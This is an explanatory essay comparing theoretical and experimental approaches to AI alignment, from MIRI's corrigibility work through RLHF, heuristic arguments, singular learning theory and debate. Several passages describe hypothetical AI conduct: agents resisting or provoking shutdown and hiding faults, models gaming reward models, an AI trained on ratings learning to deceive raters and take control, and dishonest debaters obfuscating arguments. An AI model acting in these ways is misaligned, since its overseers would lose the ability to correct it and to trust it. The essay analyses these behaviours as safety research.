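A second line of work dealt more directly with safety. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design a "corrigible" agent, one that cooperates when its developers try to correct it. They assumed that the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which scores every outcome. With almost any such function, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can usually score more by continuing to run.

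If an agent would gain from deceiving its developers, penalising deception only gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition misses. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil, which a sensible engineer would not do. They wanted an agent with no reason to deceive anyone.

To make the problem small enough for mathematics, they considered a single shutdown button. They asked for a utility function with five properties:

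1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model the agent acts once, sees whether the developers have pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious design uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and rewards shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty lies in choosing the reward. Suppose that normal running is worth 10 and that the developers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can hide a fault, which lowers the chance to 10%, or misbehave to alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either trick reduces the value of normal running to 9. With these invented numbers, the expected scores are:

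| Reward for shutting down | Do nothing | Hide a fault | Alarm the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent hides its faults if the reward for being shut down is too low, and does something alarming to get itself shut down if the reward is too high. It has no reason to interfere only when the reward matches the value of continuing to run normally, and that value keeps changing. For example, if the two match at first and the agent then wins the lottery, it has a lot to lose from shutdown.

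Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had suggested a way to keep the balance, called utility indifference. The designers add a correction to the shutdown score, which depends on the agent's first action:

```
correction = expected normal score if nobody presses
           − expected shutdown score if somebody presses
```

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not accept even a tiny loss merely to change the chance of a press, but they also proved that the design fails.

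In one failure, the agent builds other machines that nobody can stop. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Normal running is worth 10 if the machinery ignores the shutdown button and 9 if the agent makes it obey. Machinery that kept running after the button was pressed would be a disaster, with a score of minus 1,000. But the correction compensates the agent in full for that disaster, so whether or not the button is pressed, the agent expects 10 if the machinery ignores it and 9 if the machinery obeys. The agent therefore writes software that ignores the button.

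The other failure is that the agent has a reason to get itself shut down after bad news and to stop people from shutting it down after good news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal score, given that the button isn't pressed, is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm does press it. The arm therefore doubles the agent's expected score without changing the odds of heads.

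This design achieves the first property, and the fifth only in an odd sense, because the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It lacks the other three. Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of hypothetical choices might prevent the coin trick. They were less hopeful about getting the agent to maintain the shutdown machinery, because the last two properties conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal one until someone presses the button will never devote resources to keeping the button useful. They didn't prove that the five properties are incompatible, and they left open how many resources an agent should devote to staying easy to stop.

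Supporters of theory hope for results like this, which revealed a perverse incentive in a plausible safety measure without anyone having to build a dangerous machine. A tester probably would not have thought of the arm and the coin. But the theorems are about agents that maximise a known utility function. In the discussion of Soares's later essay, one participant pointed out that a powerful Go program beats people without trying to stop them from switching it off, so skill alone does not produce the problem. The theorems apply to a trained system only to the extent that it pursues goals in the wider world, and someone has to examine the system to find out how far it does.

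### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a detailed critique of this kind of research, which MIRI then called "highly reliable agent design". The research covered topics including logical uncertainty, decision theory and how an agent can trust a more powerful successor. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the argument for doing it. The best version he could find was that people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even small mistakes could be disastrous.

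Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people might at some point lose the ability to intervene. But he thought MIRI's theories had only about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of reasoning axioms to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought that if such theories were going to help with advanced systems, early versions should already be helping with current ones. A practical approximation might also lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

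Dewey was also troubled that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors to respond to it, and they mostly saw little potential in it for reducing risk. Dewey knew that this kind of evidence could mislead, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, though he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy.

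His third reason for doubt, which he held with about 75% confidence, was that other research looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason as people do, from human examples and feedback. He thought such a system would not need a perfect grasp of human wishes. Even from a vague one, it could infer that people do not want it to kill them, and it could ask when it was unsure. Overall, he put the chance that mature work of MIRI's kind would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%. He still wanted to fund some of it, because hardly anyone else would.

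Soares replied that he worried about early choices that look small but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for instance, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. He did not expect every flaw to cause a catastrophe, or think anyone would prove an advanced AI safe line by line. He thought AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a better example of the kind of theory he had in mind.

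This reply explains why basic theory can be valuable, but it does not give the example Dewey asked for, in which work like MIRI's had helped with a real system. Events since then have also favoured him on the first point, because the leading AI systems are trained networks of roughly the kind he thought the theories least likely to describe. His second bet is less settled. Developers now train language models on human examples and feedback, but the two sides disagree about whether that will keep much more capable systems aligned.

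A mathematician who works on other problems in AI safety later defended theory on different grounds. He imagined alignment problems arriving in waves, with today's language models as the first. He expected intuition to stop helping in the later waves, as it did for physicists at very small scales, so that researchers would have to rely on abstract mathematics. He thought it would be foolish to have nothing ready by then. His argument supports keeping some theorists at work, much as Dewey recommended, rather than putting theory first.

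### MIRI's change of course

MIRI began to move away from this research well before 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical work. It turned to software experiments in 2017. By 2021, participants in an online discussion with its staff were saying that it had given agent foundations a lower priority for quite a while. An independent researcher who still worked on corrigibility said he agreed more with the MIRI of 2015 than with the MIRI of 2021.

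Soares explained part of the change in a 2023 essay. He no longer thought it feasible to finish the alignment work before dangerous systems arrived, barring an uncharacteristic theoretical triumph. He also expected that understanding how an AI works, which people must do to direct it, would show them how to make it more powerful, probably before they learned to direct it, so theory might bring the danger closer. He now wanted people to stop building more capable systems altogether, with "make AI a science again" as his second choice. In Steinhardt's terms, MIRI had turned from technical research to outreach.

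MIRI's retreat is weak evidence against its method. People who think they have five years will drop even a good fifty-year project, and MIRI's leaders did not switch to prosaic alignment, which they expected to fail as well. MIRI's record before the retreat is stronger evidence. In 2015 MIRI said its problems would be useful however advanced AI was designed, "or how long it takes to get there". If that had been right, some of the results should have helped people working on neural networks by the time MIRI changed course. Dewey asked for such a case in 2017, and MIRI's defenders answered with analogies. A lack of time can explain why the theory is unfinished, but it doesn't explain as well why the finished parts have been used so little.

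Corrigibility has lasted better than the rest. Even in 2017, Dewey noted that it interested AI researchers more than MIRI's work on ideal reasoning did. The independent researcher published an agent design in 2019 and proved that it had all five properties, plus a sixth, under restrictive conditions. A philosopher has since extended the 2015 theorems, hoping to interest decision theorists in the problem. Nayebi (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, returned to the five properties at a machine ethics workshop in Singapore in January 2026, and presented corrigibility as a safety target that does not require anyone to specify all of human value. These researchers have kept MIRI's statement of the problem, which is easier to reuse than its solutions because it specifies what a safe agent should do but not how to build one.

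## The case for experiment first

### Christiano's argument of 2016

In November 2016, a year after MIRI explained why it put theory first, Paul Christiano, who had worked on agent foundations himself, argued that alignment researchers should concentrate on the kind of AI that developers already knew how to build. He was writing about "prosaic AGI", which developers would reach without any new idea about how intelligence works. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can do with their minds.

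Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required someone to understand how to think. He expected developers to train such an AI by reinforcement learning, which can raise almost any score a computer can calculate. But nobody knew how to use it to make a system carry out people's wishes. His example was an organisation run by software trained to maximise profit. It might make cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate governments and extort money. People could agree to keep such systems weak, though anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

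He saw little point in waiting for a prosaic AGI to be built, because by definition building one would not reveal anything fundamental about intelligence. Having one to study might make researchers several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do.

Christiano also put a limit on how much productivity researchers could lose by not knowing the details. If there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different approach to alignment, a researcher who picks one at random has a one in four chance of being right. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make the work at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design.

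Christiano thought the work would still be useful if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, because its developers would probably use many of the same techniques. MIRI's researchers objected that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that nobody could be confident of this, since they would have to rule out every possible solution. He added that if they were right, strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, because it might persuade developers to change course or to coordinate. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. Years of failed attempts would not rule out every possible solution, so the work could fail without producing the evidence he wanted.

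His forecast has held up well, since the leading AI systems are trained neural networks. But "prosaic" described the AI, not the research method. In 2016 he thought researchers would need some good ideas before they knew what experiments to run.

Christiano's goal is also more modest than MIRI's. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thinks MIRI counts only a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence as success. He wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans had when building them. He expects several "saving throws", meaning chances for something else to go right after one thing has gone wrong.

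### Reliability without certainty

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a more general reason to aim for less than a guarantee. They apply the ordinary methods of safety engineering to "x-risk", or existential risk, which is the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. No real system reaches zero risk, they argue, because of adversaries, rare events and hazards that nobody has thought of. Engineers can still add "nines" of reliability. A system that works with probability *p* has *k* nines, where:

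```
k = −log10(1 − p)
```

A 90% chance of success is one nine, and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. A civilisation with a 1% chance of catastrophe every year would last about a hundred years on average, and one more nine would extend that to about a thousand. Steady improvement is therefore valuable even when a single disaster would be unacceptable.

Researchers can work on safety before very capable systems exist. They can build datasets that make a vague goal measurable, find out which approaches fail, and have tools ready for a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that many early internet protocols lacked security features, which still makes the internet less secure. Soares used a similar example, the programming language C, to argue for theory, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika want empirical researchers to build safety in early.

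They accept that abstract reasoning can help find hazards. Several of the dangers on their list, such as AIs that seek power or permanently entrench one group's values, come from thinking about systems that did not exist in 2022. They consider it prudent to anticipate such dangers and want experimenters to make them less likely.

The arithmetic shows how much another nine of reliability would help, but not how to achieve it. A website operator can count failures and see whether a change has helped. Nobody can count existential catastrophes this way, so an experimenter has to count smaller failures and assume they are related to existential catastrophe.

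Tom McGrath, who had recently left his job as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, made a more direct case against theoretical safety research in 2024. He contrasted empiricism with "rationalism", by which he meant reasoning about AI mainly from arguments. One such argument is that AI might suddenly become far more capable, which could make everything learned from earlier systems irrelevant. McGrath responded that researchers can study smaller versions of such a jump, such as abrupt changes in the abilities of existing networks, or investigate whether a very fast takeoff is physically plausible.

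McGrath credited arguments with first making people think of such dangers. He also said he would put more effort into theory under certain conditions: dangerous systems are close, researchers know what the problems are, and they have no idea how to solve them. Many theorists would say these conditions hold now. He therefore disagrees with them partly about the facts and partly about method, though he wondered, much as Abelson had, whether preferring one style might be a deep part of a scientist's identity.

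### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known prosaic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A formula for a good backflip is hard to write, but people can easily say which of two short clips looks more like a backflip, and the robot learned from about 900 of these judgements.

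With a language model, the process starts with comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They adjust it until the scores predict the choices as well as possible, usually by this rule:

```
P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))
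```

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. If A scores one point more, the chance is about 73%. The reward model can then score new answers without further human judgments.

In the last stage, optimisation, the language model writes many answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. There is usually a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

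```
score to maximise = r(answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer))
```

P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and original models would give this answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model only estimates what people like. Suppose the people comparing answers tended to prefer longer ones because these were often more thorough. The reward model might learn to reward length, and the language model would then pad its answers. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that as they optimised a summary-writing model harder, the reward model's scores kept rising, but beyond a certain point people liked the summaries less.

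OpenAI applied the full method to its language model GPT-3 and described the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. About forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' answers. The developers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples and then used RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required answering from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. But it also followed bad instructions better, and when people asked for abusive text, its output was more abusive than GPT-3's.

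The preference for the smaller model doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF, because the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had none of the extra training, which also included imitating good examples. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes has also suggested that the result is probably partly due to overfitting, because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the people who judged it. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking other contractors, who had not supplied any training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often.

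ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It combined this kind of training with a free chat interface, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. DeepMind and Anthropic had built similar assistants the same year. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Anthropic soon began replacing some of the human judgements with an AI's.

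RLHF has been used far more than any product of agent foundations, and it is good evidence that prosaic researchers can change how real systems behave. It is much less clear that people can use it to supervise a system once they can no longer tell which of the system's answers is better. Christiano himself expected simple versions of the method to run into difficulties, perhaps fatal ones, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn on people too quickly for them to correct it.

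### Whether experiments study what is easy to measure

Critics of prosaic alignment work often compare it to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. For instance, human approval is easier to measure than whether a system is trying to do what people want.

Ajeya Cotra favours experiments, but in 2022 she supplied much of the material for this objection. She argued that a very capable AI trained mainly on human ratings, without specific countermeasures, would probably learn to do whatever earned high ratings. This could include deceiving the raters, and might eventually include taking control. A reader then asked why safety-minded people worked on RLHF at all, since critics thought it taught only brittle preferences and left room for deception.

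Cotra gave three reasons for working on RLHF. It was better than training an AI only on scores that a computer can calculate. Researchers needed it to work before they could test more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AIs argue with each other and a person judges. And it gave them a realistic baseline. But she thought safety researchers should no longer spend much time refining it.

In another discussion, someone who admitted to not having thought about it much suggested a stronger conclusion, that safety researchers should leave RLHF to companies and study the problems it would not solve. Their reasoning was that companies would have to make RLHF work anyway to sell their products.

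Cotra defends RLHF as a step towards something better, so her defence depends on whether anyone takes the next step. Richard Ngo, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI, thinks hardly anyone has, writing in *What just happened?* (2026) that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". In his view, debate is the only one of the more ambitious methods with substantive theoretical results, and companies have mostly used AIs to check other AIs.

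Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on supervising very capable systems, replied that researchers can't skip the simple method. If debate seemed to work, they would need to know whether the arguments had helped or whether the human judgements alone had produced the result. This is a good reason to have studied RLHF, but not a reason to expect later methods to succeed.

There is also some direct evidence that researchers measure the wrong thing. A participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* described a study that compared scores on safety benchmarks with scores for general ability. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general ability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by building a more capable model. The researchers thought intuitive arguments had been poor guides too, and wanted anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to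 report its correlation with general ability.

A similar dispute began among interpretability researchers in December 2025. The field's most ambitious goal had been to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind announced that they had moved to "pragmatic interpretability". They would choose problems that mattered for the safety of advanced AI and judge their progress by how well their methods did on related tasks they could measure now. They had already been disappointed by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. On a task such as recognising harmful requests, much simpler techniques had worked better. Leo Gao of OpenAI answered that the ambitious goal was still worth pursuing and that researchers were making progress towards it.

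Marks and Ngo discussed the same question in 2026. Marks argued that practical applications are a good way to tell real insights from illusory ones, and doubted that Ngo or anyone else could do so reliably by argument. He added that many interpretability researchers think their own field is full of shoddy work. Ngo objected that asking whether a method works yields very little information. He admired research that starts from a puzzling observation, citing Darwin, who was fascinated by birds and beetles that other people found mundane. He praised the early work on circuits, the small pieces of a network that carry out identifiable steps, but not the later work on sparse autoencoders.

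Both approaches depend on experiments, so this disagreement over explanation and performance is separate from the one over proof and testing. Marks's test is useful for catching false explanations, as the disappointment with sparse autoencoders shows. It is less useful when no present task resembles the one that will eventually matter, which is the situation that worries the critics.

### Whether alignment research sped up AI

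Ngo's main charge is that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable, often while presenting the work as safety research.

Dario Amodei has said that he pushed to build larger language models at OpenAI partly because research on human feedback needed models worth talking to. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on that research, recalled that he and his colleagues struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model search the internet, which some researchers justified by arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

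Ngo knew many of these people, and his account relies partly on memory and on guesses about motives. He had claimed that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how performance improves with scale, but he withdrew the claim after readers supplied evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months. He also reports that Christiano opposed scaling up the language models.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, had already defended his own part. He stood by his reasons for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, though he did not think all work on it was automatically good. He argued that RLHF had made little commercial difference so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. In the comments, he added that John Schulman,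 whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without Christiano's work.

The evidence on how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT is mixed. OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, one trained only by imitation and the other by RLHF, and Christiano thought comparisons showed a real but modest difference. The models may also have been trained on different data, which makes even that difference hard to interpret. His critics cited an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for insulting and threatening its users, as an example of a chatbot without RLHF. Their only evidence for how Microsoft had trained it was an outsider's guess.

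Ngo finds it suspicious that Christiano's defence left out the InstructGPT result. He describes the larger model in that comparison as having already learned from good examples, which would make RLHF look very powerful. But OpenAI's headline claim was about GPT-3 without that training. After considering Barnes's point about overfitting, Ngo accepts that the true effect might be much smaller than the hundredfold size difference suggests.

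One critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and put total investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion. He considered the extra money several times more harmful than most AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Christiano was willing to accept a 2–5% increase in investment, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. These are guesses, but they show that people can nearly agree about the investment and still disagree widely about whether ChatGPT mattered much.

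Christiano also argued that holding back could make matters worse later. If people avoid RLHF, they underestimate what AI can do, and progress is more abrupt when they discover their mistake. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Ngo replied that people used this argument to justify speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, and that in the simplest model of progress, doing things earlier lets people do more later. Another participant thought Ngo had missed the point. In this view, starting earlier does bring dangerous AI closer, but fewer computer chips exist by then, so progress is slower once AI becomes dangerous, when extra months are most valuable. The argument is coherent but fails if early success also persuades investors to pay for many more chips.

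Marks accepted that much alignment work had made AI more profitable. He thought this was nearly unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes the products better. He wanted Ngo to count the benefits as well. Current systems do far less harm than they could, and people can read a rough account of their reasoning in ordinary language. Ngo thought most of this was luck. He also said he couldn't show that the costs had exceeded the benefits, because nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

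Ngo's firmer claim is that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, an earlier reply to his use of the word, argues that it adds little to the ordinary explanations of why movements fail. Even if Ngo is right about the researchers' motives, bad reasons for doing an experiment don't make its results wrong. His charge casts more doubt on their claim that the work would help safety more than it helped AI's general progress.

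The same criticism can be made of theory, as Soares recognised, and MIRI responded by keeping much of its later research private. Marks objected that secrecy holds back science. He did not want researchers to avoid questions just because the answers might also improve AI's abilities.

One reader reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky had approved of OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers had realised too much optimisation would break their method and had measured how much it could withstand, which he called unprecedented at the time. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking the work on RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

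## The case for needing both styles

In 1983 Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the early robot Shakey, argued in his presidential address to AI's main American society that the field needed both neats and scruffies. He wanted a larger role for the neat style, and thought programs should hold much of their knowledge in a logic-like form, with a smaller place for ad hoc structures.

In his later history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) thought that scruffies were better at exploring beyond well-established theory, and that neats codify new knowledge "so that it can be taught, written about, and thus remembered". For SAM, the Yale group explored by writing scripts. Abelson's plan to write down the rules that stop a customer from eating the bill was a start on the codifying.

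Nilsson did some work in both styles. He counted himself among the logicists, but he spent part of 1990 and 1991 in the laboratory of Rodney Brooks, whose robots had no central model of the world. There he developed a language for controlling robots that respond continuously to what they sense.

People who say that a field needs both styles can mean at least three things. They may want the two camps to work side by side. They may expect them to take turns, with builders finding something that works and theorists explaining it later. Or they may want a single project to combine the styles, using a model to predict what a system will do and the system to test the prediction. Nilsson's division of labour fits the first two readings better than the third, since exploring and codifying can be jobs for different people at different times.

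### Cohen's survey of a 1990 conference

Paul Cohen, of the University of Massachusetts, wanted researchers to combine the two styles and measured how rarely they did. For his 1991 paper, *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, one person read the 160 papers from the 1990 US national AI conference, leaving out ten that he did not understand or could not fit into the survey's scheme.

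A paper was "model-centred" if it presented or analysed formal models or algorithms, and "system-centred" if it presented or analysed a system, meaning several components working together on a task too large for one algorithm. Hybrid papers did both, and one paper did neither. Cohen associated the two main groups with the neat and scruffy styles.

| Kind of paper | Number | Analysed its own contribution | Had expectations beyond "it works" |
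|---|---|---|---|
| Model-centred | 104 | 79% | 22% |
| System-centred | 37 | 43% | 11% |
| Hybrid | 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The last column counts papers that made a prediction, followed up a result, or reported something negative or unexpected. The analysis column uses slightly different boundaries between the groups.

The model-centred papers were remote from practical problems, as a scruffy would expect. About three-quarters of them gave no example or only an abstract one, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. But the system builders did little testing. About 41% of their papers described nothing beyond a single example. Among the papers that described repeated trials, only 36% of the system-centred ones reported how well the system performed, compared with 91% of the model-centred ones.

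Cohen blamed this on the builders' lack of models. Lenat and Feigenbaum had hoped that experiments would surprise researchers, but Cohen objected that nobody can be surprised without first expecting something. Only 25 of the papers stated a hypothesis or prediction, and two of those were system-centred.

One of his examples of joined work began with a neural network that was unexpectedly good at scheduling problems. Steven Minton and colleagues ran experiments to find out why, and traced its success to a simple rule called min-conflicts: take a variable that breaks a constraint and give it the value that conflicts with the fewest others. They then used the rule in a scheduling program of their own, for tasks such as assigning payloads to the space shuttle. They also derived a limit on how often the rule picks a wrong value:

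```
P(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) × e^(−2(pc − d)² / c)
```

Here each variable has *k* possible values, only one of them right, and takes part in *c* constraints. A wrong value breaks any given constraint with probability *p*, so it causes about *pc* conflicts. If *d* variables still have to change, the right value can conflict only with those, so it causes at most *d* conflicts. So the rule makes a mistake only if some wrong value happens to cause *d* or fewer conflicts.

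If *k* is 4, *c* is 100 and *p* is 0.3, the chance of a mistake is at most about 0.1% when ten variables still have to change, and at most about 41% when twenty do. The formula explains why the rule works and predicts that the rule will give little guidance far from a solution. A builder would not have learned either of these things only by watching the network succeed.

Cohen proposed that researchers routinely study a system's environment, model how the system's design affects its behaviour, build the system, predict what it will do, test the prediction, explain any failure and generalise the model. No paper at the conference did all seven.

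The survey is good evidence that the styles had separated, but weaker evidence that combining them works better. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the papers the same way. Only eight papers combined the styles, and their researchers may simply have been better than average. Conference papers are also short, so a project that combined both styles could have published its theory and its system separately.

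Cohen found a fault in alternating between theory and system-building, which he called the synchronisation problem. Builders need a model while designing a system, but the theory often comes long after. For example, researchers gave a probabilistic account of the "certainty factors" in the medical program MYCIN about a decade later. Cohen thought that developing models and systems together would reduce the delay.

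Cohen dealt less well with an objection from Matt Ginsberg, a theorist. Ginsberg argued that building AI systems was premature, just as medieval chemists' attempts to turn lead into gold were premature before nuclear physics. Cohen replied that anyone unwilling to dismiss either camp has to accept the goals of both. But Ginsberg's claim was about the order of work, and someone can want both a theory and a system while believing that the system has to wait.

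### Heuristic arguments

Several alignment projects now try to combine the two styles, which only eight papers did in 1990. One belongs to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. ARC is looking for something between a proof and a test. A proof that a large neural network never does a certain harmful thing seems out of reach, while a million tests will probably miss a harmful action that occurs once in a billion cases.

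A heuristic argument estimates how often the harmful behaviour occurs from the structure of the network. It treats two events as independent until someone points out a connection between them. For example, if each of two internal signals appears on one input in a thousand, the first estimate is that both appear on one in a million. If someone then shows that both respond to the same word, the estimate rises. A proof never needs this kind of revision, but it establishes nothing until it is complete.

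The method assumes that there are connections to find whenever something unlikely happens. In 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC turned this assumption into a precise conjecture about random reversible circuits. A circuit that maps 3*n* bits to 3*n* bits has 2^(2*n*) possible inputs that end in *n* zeros. Each has a probability of about 2^(−*n*) of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so one expects about 2^*n* such inputs, or about a thousand when *n* is 10. It would be extremely unlikely for a circuit to have none unless something in its structure prevented them.

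Neyman conjectured that every such circuit has a short explanation that a fast checking program would accept, and that the same program would accept no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, some striking regularities have no explanation that anyone could check, which would be a serious problem for ARC's plan.

ARC has also run experiments. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton chose words that small language models rarely produce, with rates between one input in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. They measured the true rates with more than four billion runs, then tested how well several methods could estimate them from about 65,000. Some methods extrapolated from the network's internal activity, which is closer to ARC's theory. Others searched for inputs that made the word more likely, then adjusted the estimate to account for the search. Both kinds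 beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods did best.

In January 2026 ARC published a set of tiny networks as test cases for understanding networks completely. The largest that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and they had tried and failed to understand one with 432. Leading language models have many billions. ARC has at least learned from these experiments how far its theory has to go, while MIRI's theorists had no comparable way to find out.

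### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe statistical models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are models of this kind, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how complex a trained network really is. Watanabe's alternative is the learning coefficient, λ. It describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as one tolerates less error:

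```
volume of settings with extra error below ε  ≈  constant × ε^λ
```

(The full formula can also have a logarithmic factor.) Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its error is *w*². To keep the error below 0.0001, *w* must be within 0.01 of zero, and λ is 1/2. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, *w* only has to be within 0.1 of zero, and λ is 1/4. The range of good settings is ten times as wide for the second model, which is simpler under the theory even though both models have one parameter.

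Watanabe proved that an ideal Bayesian learner with *n* examples prefers the kind of solution for which this quantity is lowest, leaving out smaller terms:

```
n × (average error) + λ × log(n)
```

Suppose a crude solution has an average error of 0.10 and a λ of 10, and a better one has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 50. With a thousand examples, the totals are about 169 and 395, so learning favors the crude solution. With ten thousand, the totals are about 1,092 and 961, so it favors the better one. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in stages, with fairly sudden shifts from simple solutions to complicated ones.

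In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues looked for such stages in a language model with about three million parameters. They estimated λ throughout training and used the points where it levelled off to divide training into periods. These periods matched changes in what the model could do. It first learned which words tend to follow each other, then learned longer phrases, and later developed a mechanism for continuing a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text.

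A result from January 2026 is closer to alignment. George Wang and Murfet trained small networks to check whether brackets balance, a task in which more than one algorithm can answer every training example correctly. They could influence which algorithm a network learned by using the theory to adjust the training data. Alignment researchers similarly worry that a system that behaves well in training may be following a rule that fails elsewhere.

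Brackets are very different from human intentions, and the researchers knew in advance which algorithms were possible. The theorems also describe an ideal learner with very many examples, whereas developers train networks by making small adjustments that reduce the error. Experiments have to show whether the predictions hold for networks trained this way, and the strongest experiments so far concern small models.

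### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AIs by debate, with a judge who knows less than either debater. They supported the idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

A judge with limited time can settle a problem if someone supplies an answer that is easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. These problems form a class called NP. Irving and his colleagues showed that a debate between perfect players lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

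Debate can make a claim easier to judge, as in chess played on a board of fixed size with a limit on the number of moves. To check a claim that White can force a win, a judge working alone would have to search an enormous tree of moves. In a debate, one side names a move for White, the other names Black's best reply, and they continue to the end of a single game. The judge only has to look at the final position. If the claim is false, a perfect opponent will always have a reply that stops White from winning.

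Real debaters are not perfect. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could break a false claim into many steps, at least one of them wrong, so that neither side could find the error. They called these "obfuscated arguments". The experiment showed that an assumption of the theorem mattered, and theorists went back to work on the rules.

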